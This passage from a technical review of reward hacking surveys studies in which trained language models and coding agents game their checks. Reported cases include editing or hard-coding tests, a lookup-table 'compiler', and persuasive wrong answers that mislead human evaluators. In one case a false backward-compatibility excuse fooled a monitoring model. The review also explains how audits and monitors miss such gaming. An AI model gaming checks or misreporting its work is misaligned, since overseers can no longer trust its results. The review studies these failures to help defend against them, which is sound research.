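| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Naming the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Training with the two verifiers that ignored superfluous features led the model to pad its explanations. In a typical case, it cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision produced no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, because nearly every attempt named the right decision and GRPO provides no signal when a whole group passes.

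Selection error alone didn't predict the outcome. A verifier with heavy random noise had a selection error of 0.308 but didn't cause padding, because the model couldn't exploit the noise. Predicting the outcome also required the direction of the error and a short trial run to see how quickly the reward reached its maximum. In ten further runs with other settings, the verifier that rewarded sufficient citations always did some harm, but the researchers could not explain why the amount varied.

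A developer with an ordinary task can't calculate true scores, but can write pairs of good and bad answers by hand and check whether the verifier scores the good one higher. This tests only the kinds of bad answer the developer thought to include.

### Why no single reward is enough

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that a reward for coding agents should be cheap enough to compute during training, reflect what the user wants, and remain hard to exploit when a model is trained to maximise it. The paper finds that common methods each have only two of these properties. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what users want. Language-model judges are cheap and check more of it, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert reviewers check much of it and are hard to fool, but they cost too much.

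The team's experiments support combining methods. In one experiment, a monitor read the full log of each training run on programming tasks and reduced the reward when the agent had used a known shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. After each round of training, a reviewing agent checked new runs for unfamiliar shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

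| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests overall but solved many more tasks without a detected shortcut, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the worse model. The monitor also defined what counted as a shortcut in these results, so tasks solved with a trick missing from its list would be counted in the first row. The improvement in that row is too large to dismiss, but its exact size depends on how complete the list was.

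The team concludes that sustained training on an imperfect measure inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that developers must keep improving verifiers as models improve. The isomorphic verifier is a partial counterexample, since it kept the gap near zero for a whole training run. But it worked on a narrow task with a precise definition of success, which most of what people want from a coding agent lacks.

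### The effect on each kind of gaming

As with state inspection, a verifier that ignores the agent's account of its work doesn't reward false claims of completion. It doesn't penalize them either, so an agent can go on making them in messages to users. Concealing a failure doesn't increase the reward, because a failure affects the reward only if the check covers the part that failed, regardless of what the agent reports.

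Arguing persuasively for a wrong answer doesn't help it pass an answer key, unit test or proof checker, because the result doesn't depend on the argument. Persuasion becomes a problem again when the verifier is a language model. Persuasive errors can also survive in the reasoning behind a correct final answer, since an answer check covers only the answer.

Rewards computed by programs mostly eliminate work for show, but it can return in another form when the checker rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. If the user wanted English, the model made its answers less useful to get credit for being right, an example of what Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

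When a program computes the reward, an agent can still readily exploit shortcuts specific to the program's checks. Training finds these shortcuts more reliably than a human tester does, and it spreads any that work on many tasks. Better tests leave fewer shortcuts to exploit, as does adding a reader of the logs. An agent that can write to the verifier's files can also tamper with them, and if it can overwrite its tests, it has a shortcut that works on every task.

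## Random deep audits

Verifiers check every attempt, so each check has to be quick, and quick checks leave things out. An audit is a slow, thorough check of a sampled piece of work that establishes whether it is correct. The auditor might read the whole log, inspect the environment, run a much larger set of tests or ask an expert to redo the work. Few developers could do this for every run, but many could do it for one run in ten or one in a thousand.

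Developers can use such a sample to estimate how often an agent's work is bad, deter the agent from doing bad work, or correct the reward that trains it. Estimation is by far the easiest. A few hundred audits can give a useful estimate, but auditing even a third of all accepted work can fail to correct a model's training.

### How many audits it takes to find a problem

Suppose that a share h of an agent's runs contains some fault. An auditor picks n runs at random and never misses the fault. Each audited run is clean with probability 1 − h, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one faulty run is

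1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Share of faulty runs | Chance that 100 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

For rare faults, the last column is close to 3/h. The total number of runs hardly matters, so a developer learns about as much from 300 audits whether there were ten thousand runs or a million. If those 300 audits find no faults, the developer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

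Measuring how often faults occur takes more audits than detecting that they occur. If 300 audits find three faulty runs, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. An auditor who misses half the faults needs twice as many audits to find the same number. If 1% of runs are faulty, an auditor who wrongly flags 1% of good runs will raise about as many false alarms as real ones.

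The sample also has to be random. An auditor who picks suspicious runs will find more faults per audit, but can't tell from those runs how common faults are among all runs.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage a fault at a rate of about 1% can do. In its environment, a model gets some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and its answer and the file containing the test, so it can pass by changing the target to an easier one or by rewriting the test to always return true. The researchers could check each expression against the original numbers, so they knew exactly which passes were accepted errors, or hacks.

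Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed the test, and fine-tuned smaller models on them before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were hacks. Six of the eight models they tried did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. When fine-tuned first, one of those six, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up hacking on 96.3% of the problems, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, still never learned to hack.

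Filtering by test result could not have removed the hacks, since they had all passed the test. By the formula above, about 250 random audits of the filtered data would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one hack, which would have been reason enough to check the rest. The exact rate of hacks in the data also matters. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning, but about 80% of the time when Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller dataset in which at least 5% of the solutions were hacks.

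Audits can also track a training run, which the verifier's own records can't do reliably. In the earlier example of rising reward and falling correctness, the hacked share of accepted responses went from 0.2 to 0.6. Auditing 100 accepted responses at each point would measure that share to within about 10 percentage points, easily enough to detect the 40-point rise. Detecting the smaller fall in correct responses, from 0.40 to 0.32, would take several hundred audits at each point.

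### When the threat of an audit deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent and an auditor.

Suppose the auditor checks each piece of work with probability p_audit. The agent earns r_good for good work, and also for bad work that nobody audits. If an audit exposes bad work, the agent earns the lower amount r_bad, which may be negative. Bad work also brings an extra gain g, audited or not. For example, earlier training may have taught a model to prefer a plausible wrong answer to an admission that it doesn't know. The expected returns are then

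good work: r_good

bad work: (1 − p_audit) · r_good + p_audit · r_bad + g.

Good work pays better exactly when

p_audit · (r_good − r_bad) > g.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for good work or undetected bad work, −1 for bad work that an audit exposes, and an extra 0.2 for bad work whether or not it is caught. The gap between reward and penalty is 2, so audits deter the agent if they cover more than 10% of its work. At 5%, bad work earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 1.10, more than the 1 for good work. At 15%, it earns only 0.90. A developer could also change the penalty to −9, which widens the gap to 10, and audit just over 2% of the work. Severe penalties therefore seem to be an easy substitute for frequent audits.

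This works if the audit rate stays fixed. But auditors respond to incentives too, whether they are people with a budget or, as in this paper, a second model in training. Let the auditor gain v for exposing bad work, lose w when the work it audited turns out to be good, and pay a cost c for every audit. If a share x of the work is good, an audit brings the auditor

(1 − x) · v − x · w − c,

which is positive only if x < (v − c)/(v + w). With v = 1, w = 0.5 and c = 0.1, auditing pays as long as less than 60% of the work is good.

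Now suppose the developer raises the penalty. The agent behaves better for a while, so the auditor finds less, and once more than 60% of the work is good, each audit costs more than it brings in. The auditor cuts back until the agent is again indifferent between good and bad work. The two sides balance where neither gains by changing:

x = (v − c)/(v + w) and p_audit = g/(r_good − r_bad).

The agent's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate, and the share of good work depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

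| Change | Audit rate at the balance point | Share of good work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 60% |
| Penalty for exposed bad work rises from −1 to −9 | 2% | 60% |
| Auditor's reward for exposing bad work rises from 1 to 3 | 10% | 83% |

A harsher penalty therefore reduces auditing without raising compliance, while rewarding the auditor more for finding faults raises compliance. Behaviour doesn't generally settle at the balance point, so these figures are not forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the developer should keep adjusting both parties' rewards. Their model also allows a simpler solution, which is to take the decision away from the auditor. If a rule requires audits of 15% of the work regardless of what they find, the audit rate doesn't fall when behaviour improves. The rule has to stay in place through a long series of audits that find nothing, when someone is most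 likely to question the expense.

### An experiment with an agent and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues tested adjustable rewards on programming problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor reads each program and either writes a single test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass. The researchers also run the benchmark's own tests, which show whether the program was correct and whether the auditor was right.

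The solver and auditor train in turn. After each round, a controller chooses the next set of rewards from eight options, favouring those that have produced good outcomes on separate problems. It scores a correct program that the auditor leaves alone at 1, a bug that the auditor catches at 0.5, declining to answer at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected bug at −1.

Over 80 rounds, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses. Their share ended at 59.8% and 60.8% in two runs with fixed rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver trained without an auditor. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the share of wrong programs was 57%, against 84% for the better-scoring of the two fixed-reward models. But the solver also declined to answer much more often. It solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than that fixed-reward model, and by the researchers' own table of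 values it did worse than the starting model.

Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence through occasional audits. The benchmark's tests checked every program, so the reward could distinguish an undetected bug from a correct answer. In real use, a bug that the auditor misses looks like good work. The experiment does suggest that a changing reward can teach a model to decline when it would otherwise guess.

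### Why a trained model is not a rational offender

A taxpayer who learns that the authorities audit one return in ten can become honest before being audited, but reinforcement learning changes a model only through rewards its own attempts have received. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly say that an agent has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more likely.

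Audits have no effect on a behaviour until they catch an instance of it. Suppose a model fakes a result in one run in 10,000 and the developer audits a tenth of all runs. An audit will catch a faked result about once in 100,000 runs, and by then the model will have received the full reward for about nine others. The model might also change its behaviour because its prompt says that audits happen, but METR's attempts to discourage reward hacking through the prompt give little reason to expect this.

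Once training ends, rewards and penalties no longer change the model. Audits of a deployed agent can still help its developer decide whether to withdraw it or train it further.

The inspection condition still applies on average over many attempts. If audits catch bad work often enough and the penalty is large enough, bad work earns less reward than good work, and training will usually favour good work. However, GRPO scores attempts against others in the same group, so the same penalty can have a strong effect in one group and none in another. Research on correcting the training signal addresses this problem.

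### Adding a separate push against accepted errors

Moya and colleagues, whose analysis of flawed verifiers appears in the previous section, leave the verifier's reward alone and add a second influence on training. From the hacks that audits expose, the method estimates the direction u in which a small change to the model's parameters would most quickly make hacks more likely. Let v be the direction that most quickly raises acceptance, which is where ordinary training goes. Each step then follows

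v − λu⊥,

where λ sets the strength of the correction and u⊥ is what remains of u after removing the part that points along v.

Removing that part protects correct responses. Hacks and correct responses have a lot in common, since both pass the verifier, so simply moving away from hacks can make both rarer. In a simulation without the removal, both did become rarer at first. Because u⊥ is at right angles to v, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so whatever the correction takes away from hacks it adds to correct responses. Hacks become less likely overall if the correction is stronger than the pull of ordinary training, which happens when

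λ‖u⊥‖² > u · v.

The guarantee assumes that audits cover every kind of hack the model produces and that each step follows these directions exactly. With partial audits, the method weights each exposed hack by one divided by its chance of being audited. If the auditor checks a quarter of the accepted responses, each hack it finds counts four times. The estimate of u is then right on average, but it becomes noisier as audits become rarer, and a single step may move the model in a bad direction.

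The language-model experiment used the digit-replacement task from the previous section, where training with GRPO alone ended with 99.4% of responses accepted but only 2.2% correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor checked every accepted response, and 95.2% when it checked a random quarter of them. This is a large improvement, but it comes from a model with half a billion parameters on a task with one obvious hack.

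### Punishing a hack instead of cancelling its reward

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which accepted responses an auditor should check and what reward a hack should get when an audit exposes it. They took models that had already learned to hack in about a quarter of their responses and trained them for 40 more steps under different audit schemes. Qwen3-4B was trained on LeetCode programming problems in an environment where a response can supply its own tests, and Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Countdown-Code. In both cases, the audit was a stronger check that the model couldn't influence.

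On the LeetCode problems, a response that passes the ordinary check gets a reward of a = 3.5, and a well-formed response that fails gets b = 0.5. The researchers give an exposed hack a reflected penalty of 2b − a = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, rather than the 0.5 it might get as a failed attempt. The penalty is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it.

The difference is visible in a group of 16 responses, of which four are hacks and twelve are honest failures. The table gives each response's advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation.

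| Reward for each hack | Group's mean reward | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Scoring the hacks as ordinary failures makes all the rewards in the group equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. This cancels the reinforcement but does not weaken a habit the model already has. The reflected penalty exactly reverses the original reinforcement.

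Hacking can persist even when the auditor checks every accepted response, if exposed hacks count as ordinary failures. In three LeetCode runs with this setup, hacks made up 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% of responses in the last ten steps. With the reflected penalty, there were no hacks in any of the three runs.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

An unexposed hack gains the most when few other responses in its group pass. For a group of K responses of which k pass, and in which all the others get the failure reward, the advantage of each passing response is

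√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

With K = 16, this advantage is 3.75 when one response passes, 0.97 when eight pass and 0.25 when fifteen pass. Auditing a hack reverses its advantage, so the correction is almost four times as large in a group with one pass as in a group with eight. Groups with few passes also tend to come from hard tasks, where a pass is more suspicious. In the first five training steps, 55–63% of audits in low-pass groups exposed a hack, compared with 44–46% of audits in randomly chosen groups.

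Li, Wang and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in order of pass count, starting with the fewest passes, until they have checked a set fraction of all accepted responses. They prove that this order is best if audits become less valuable as the pass count rises. The proof compares it only with other schemes that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every exposed hack the same reward.

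The table compares schemes on the LeetCode problems. The schemes with audits all used the reflected penalty and an audit budget of 33% of accepted responses, and each had three runs.

| What the auditor checks | Hacks as a share of all responses in the last ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (one run) | 53% |
| Single accepted responses, at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups, at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

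Random audits did little to reduce hacking, but auditing responses in a targeted order, with the same penalty and budget rule, almost eliminated it within about ten steps. Targeting also required only about half as many audits, because the budget is a fraction of accepted responses and fewer responses were accepted once hacking had stopped. In a single pair of Countdown-Code runs, hacks made up 0.08% of late responses with targeted audits and 50.12% with random ones. Suppressing hacks did not noticeably improve the share of LeetCode problems the model solved, but on new Countdown-Code problems the model with targeted audits had a solve rate 5.3 percentage points higher than the one with random audits.

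The inspection condition offers a simple explanation for why random audits fail, although Li, Wang and colleagues do not put it this way. An exposed LeetCode hack drops from 3.5 points to −2.5. If the auditor exposes a third of the hacks, they still average about 1.5, three times the score of an honest failure, so hacking still scores better on problems the model cannot solve. The reflected penalty subtracts twice what a hack gained over an honest failure, so random audits would have to cover more than half of the accepted responses to remove that advantage. Targeted audits avoid this requirement because they cover nearly all the passes in the groups where hacking raises reward most. This explanation is rough because the calculation leaves out the rescaling within groups.

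A harsher penalty, Becker's remedy for a low audit rate, has limited effect under GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of an advantage is capped, at 3.75 for a group of 16, however severe the penalty. In a fully audited group that contains only hacks and ordinary failures, penalties of −0.25 and −2.5 have practically the same effect, and in one LeetCode run the milder penalty also suppressed hacking.

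Targeted audits also need a minimum budget. When they covered 20% of accepted responses, late hacking in two runs was 0.1% and 0.3%. At 10%, it was 40% and 45%, because the corrections in the audited groups were too few to outweigh the rewards for hacks everywhere else. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% budget suppressed hacking for about 15 steps, but it then returned and reached 45% when training continued. Multiplying the correction by about three after the rescaling did work at 10%, but Li, Wang and colleagues tried that only once.

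A developer may be able to test an audit plan before committing to it. For 39 runs, the researchers took a snapshot of the starting model's responses to about 1,000 prompts and calculated whether the plan would push hacks up or down overall. This direction correctly predicted whether hacking would persist or disappear in 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. The size of the push was less informative, and an audit rule that looked better than the targeted scheme on the snapshots did worse in training.

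### The cost of unbiased random corrections

Random audits can also suppress hacking if the correction makes up for the hacks the auditor missed. The standard statistical method is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each observed correction by the probability of observing it. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8, so the correction is −2. If the auditor checks 28% of passes, each exposed hack loses 2/0.28 = 7.14 and ends up with −5.94. The average reward across exposed and unexposed hacks is then −0.8, exactly as in a full audit.

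Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman apply a related correction to whole groups of coding attempts in a 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*. As Li, Wang and colleagues describe it, the post deals with recorded runs of software-engineering agents, where the cheap check is a subset of a project's tests and the expensive one is the full suite. For each group, one can calculate the advantages from the cheap check, A_cheap, and those that a full audit would give, A_full. A group that escapes the audit keeps A_cheap. An audited group gets

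A_cheap + (A_full − A_cheap)/p_audit.

The average is A_full, so the training signal is correct in expectation. Random auditing adds variance equal to (A_full − A_cheap)² times (1 − p_audit)/p_audit. The second factor is about 2.6 at an audit rate of 28% and 9 at 10%.

Sakib and colleagues measured this variance without training a model. To reduce it, they favour auditing groups with *more* passes, whereas *Audit Where Hacks Pay* favours groups with fewer. Sakib and colleagues want to estimate the full-audit signal accurately, while the order in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* is meant to give the strongest push against hacks. The best order for reducing variance may also depend on the task. When Li, Wang and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce variance in Countdown-Code, groups with fewer passes got more audits.

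They also trained models in Countdown-Code with each of the two unbiased corrections. Both reduced late hacking to about 2% or less, but the models solved fewer new problems than models trained with targeted audits. The gap was 6.1–11.8 percentage points for the correction to individual rewards and 8.0–11.5 points for the correction to groups. Both corrections try to reproduce the signal of a full audit, and models trained with full audits came within about two points of the targeted scheme. The loss therefore came from the corrections' randomness and the way they spread audits across groups, rather than from the signal itself. One run that kept the group correction but allocated audits by pass count recovered most of the loss.

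Targeted auditing reduces noise but introduces bias, so its signal differs from that of a full audit even on average. In this setting, it gave about the same accuracy as a full audit with 28% of the labels. On LeetCode, the group correction did about as well as targeting, but even widespread hacking barely changed accuracy on those problems, so this was a weak test of the two methods.

### Why random audits worked in one study and failed in another

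Moya and colleagues got 95.2% correct responses by auditing a random quarter of accepted responses. When Li, Wang and colleagues audited a random third, hacks grew to as much as 56% of responses. The size of the audit budget can't explain the difference, since the scheme that failed had the larger budget.

The form of the correction probably explains much of the difference in results. The successful method gave each detected hack extra weight to account for those the auditor missed, while the failed schemes applied the same penalty no matter how few hacks they caught. The Countdown-Code results support this explanation, because random audits suppressed hacking there once the correction included this weighting.

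But scaling isn't sufficient. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried Moya and colleagues' correction in Countdown-Code, with random audits of 28% of passes, and late hacking rose to 64.8%. Without the step that protects acceptance, it was 15.2%. They attribute the rise to the method leaving the verifier's reward in place, so that every training step keeps reinforcing hacks while the correction is orthogonal to that reward. This was one run of an adapted version, which the theoretical guarantees don't cover. The original version had ruined the model within a single training step.

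We can only infer why the method did so well on the digit task, because no experiment has varied one factor at a time. The digit task offered the same hack in every prompt, and its model had already seen many correct responses during fine-tuning, so when training pushed it away from the hack, it could produce correct responses instead. In Countdown-Code, some puzzles may be too hard for the model, in which case it would fail without the hack. The models also differed in size (half a billion parameters versus three billion), but neither study tested whether size matters.

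Both papers assume that the auditor is reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push a model towards them, just as a weak one does. Neither paper tests an audit that is expensive in practice, because a program can compute exact answers for the digit task and Countdown-Code, and the LeetCode problems have proper test suites. The largest model in either study has four billion parameters, and the 40-step runs are too short to show whether hacking returns later.

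### What audits do to each kind of gaming

The strongest evidence concerns check-specific shortcuts and tampering. In small models, audits that used the original problem almost eliminated tampering, such as rewriting a test or changing a target, but only with enough coverage and a correction that discouraged it. At lower budgets, or with an unscaled penalty and randomly chosen work, audits narrowed the gap little or not at all. Closing the gap also depends on keeping the audit out of the agent's reach.

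An agent gains nothing by concealing a failure or falsely claiming completion in an audited run, provided that the auditor establishes what happened independently of the agent's account. In unaudited runs, it gains as much as before. Audits therefore reduce the incentive for both by an amount that depends on the audit rate and the correction, and rare cases may go unpunished for a long time.

The effect of audits on work done for show is less certain, and none of these experiments measured it. An auditor who judges the value of the work has no reason to reward padding, but the ordinary grader still grades the unaudited runs and may keep rewarding padding there. If auditors tend to condemn good work that lacks documentation, agents also have a reason to write documentation that nobody else wants.

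A deep audit will expose some errors that convinced the first grader, because the auditor can take more time, repeat the calculation or consult a second expert. If an error still convinces the auditor, they will confirm the reward and record the mistake as verified work.

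## Ground truth held back from the agent

An audit establishes the truth about an agent's work after it is done, often to correct the reward. A developer can also establish the ground truth in advance and withhold it from both the agent and its reward. The developer might set aside some tests, keep some answers private, or include tasks that have no honest solution. The agent works for its ordinary score, which the developer then compares with a score based on the withheld ground truth.

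Held-back truth can't discourage gaming during training, but it shows the developer how much of a score to believe.

### Reading the gap

Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks. Its ordinary grader accepts 80 of the solutions, but tests that neither the agent nor the grader has seen show that only 60 are correct. The gap of 20 percentage points estimates what Lang and colleagues write as J_obs − J, the difference between the work's apparent and actual value.

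That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so different patterns of error can produce the same gap. The grader may have accepted 20 wrong solutions and rejected no correct ones, or it may have accepted 30 wrong ones and rejected 10 correct ones. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to compare the two verdicts task by task rather than only the totals. Chance also makes the gap uncertain. With 30 errors in one direction and 10 in the other, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 points.

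A gap can also arise without gaming, because an honest agent will do worse on the held-back tests if they are harder than the visible ones. A change in the gap is therefore better evidence of gaming than its size. Suppose that before training the grader accepted 60 solutions, of which 55 were correct, and wrongly rejected none. If training then raised the number accepted by 20 but the number correct by only 5, three quarters of the apparent improvement was not real.

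### Wrong answers that people learned to approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks for which they already had ground truth. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answers. In the other, the model wrote a program, and about 34 unit tests per problem checked whether it was correct.

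The training rewards came from cheaper substitutes for human judgement. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on users' preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

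The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
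| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how much more convincing the wrong outputs became. In the first setup, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than random guessing would have been.

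Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting careless. But the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. Evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and the programs passed them. On the questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently.

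Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the ground truth. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in evaluators' tendency to approve wrong outputs was much smaller than with the substitute rewards. Since the training method was the same, the substitute rewards probably caused the difference.

Not all of these are strictly persuasive errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read closely in three minutes, so the evaluators had the evidence but could use only part of it. The programming result is closer to a check-specific shortcut, since the reward consisted of two tests. Still, a developer who tracked only human approval would have recorded progress in all three setups. Reading a few examples might not have helped, because developers can be misled in the same way as the evaluators.

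More recent benchmarks show a similar gap in coding agents, with visible tests in place of the human evaluators. The size of the gap varies greatly with the task and the kind of ground truth the developers hold back.

### Withholding a random share of the tests

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses 154 difficult contest-programming problems. For each one, the agent gets a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it can edit. The researchers remove a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. For nine of the problems, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement, so an honest solution can fail.

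The table shows what three agents did in this experiment, published in November 2025. A partial rule is a solution that handles some inputs correctly and guesses the rest, for example by always answering 0 when the input is large.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-coded test cases, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
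| Changed the test file before testing, same problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Submitted a partial rule, same problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded test cases, 9 faulty problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A solution raises an alarm when it passes every visible test but fails a withheld one. This happened in 14 of the 462 runs. Human reviewers classified seven of these solutions as hacks and three as partial rules. The other four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

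Across all the runs, the paper's categories add up to 14 hacks, so the withheld tests caught half of them. Three of the others failed the visible tests too and gained nothing. Four passed everything, although in one the agent edited the test script and then submitted a correct solution. Three of Claude Code's partial rules also passed every test. Tests withheld at random from a weak set miss the same errors as the visible ones, so they catch an agent that memorised the visible cases more reliably than one that found a partial rule that passes the whole set.

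GPT-5 did better as a judge. It read only the problem and the final solution, and in 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code it raised three false alarms and missed two hacks. Four of the errors were on the faulty problems. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the reviewers examined the submissions that some detector had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. Contest solutions are also short, which makes them easier to judge than changes to a large codebase.

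### Withholding a different kind of test

The hidden tests can instead cover situations that the visible ones leave out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole system, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, from a written specification. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both in the same query. A reference implementation passes both sets, which shows that the tests don't contradict each other.

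For an implementation c, the measure is

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests it passes and s_test the share of hidden ones.

In the most blatant case, an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run discarded the real compiler because it kept only the candidate with the highest visible score.

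Most of the gaps had more ordinary causes. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the parts couldn't share information. In results published in May 2026, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had a gap of roughly 43–48 points under three search methods, although its visible scores were nearly perfect. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

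Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so even an agent that did its best would often have a gap. For example, they tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost the whole gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the tests used during its development had never checked for that. A gap shows that the visible score is too high, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

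An earlier version of the study gives better evidence that optimisation itself widens the gap. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The public score measured each program's speed in isolation, and the private score measured the training speed of a full model that used it. The share of tasks whose public score improved exceeded the share whose private score improved by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

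### Tasks that only cheating can pass

With ordinary withheld tests, a developer still has to separate cheating from honest failure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the description. In a one-off task, a single test requires a wrong value, such as f(2) = 5 when the description implies 4. In a conflicting task, the tests require both values. The agent is told to follow the description and leave the tests alone. If it passes, it must have broken these instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate and should be zero for an ideal agent.

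The agents could usually see and edit the tests. On tasks built from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions. On the conflicting versions, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On one-off versions of short contest problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, and o3 made two objects compare as unequal at first and equal later, so contradictory tests could both pass.

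Some of these rates depended heavily on the instructions. On conflicting contest problems, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Letting the agent stop and ask for a human also lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Impossible tasks can also test other detectors, because every passing run is a confirmed case of cheating. Language models that read these runs caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database connector use new option names instead of outdated ones. The altered test required an outdated name, so the agent wrote code that preferred it and explained this as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring the run,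 accepted the explanation.

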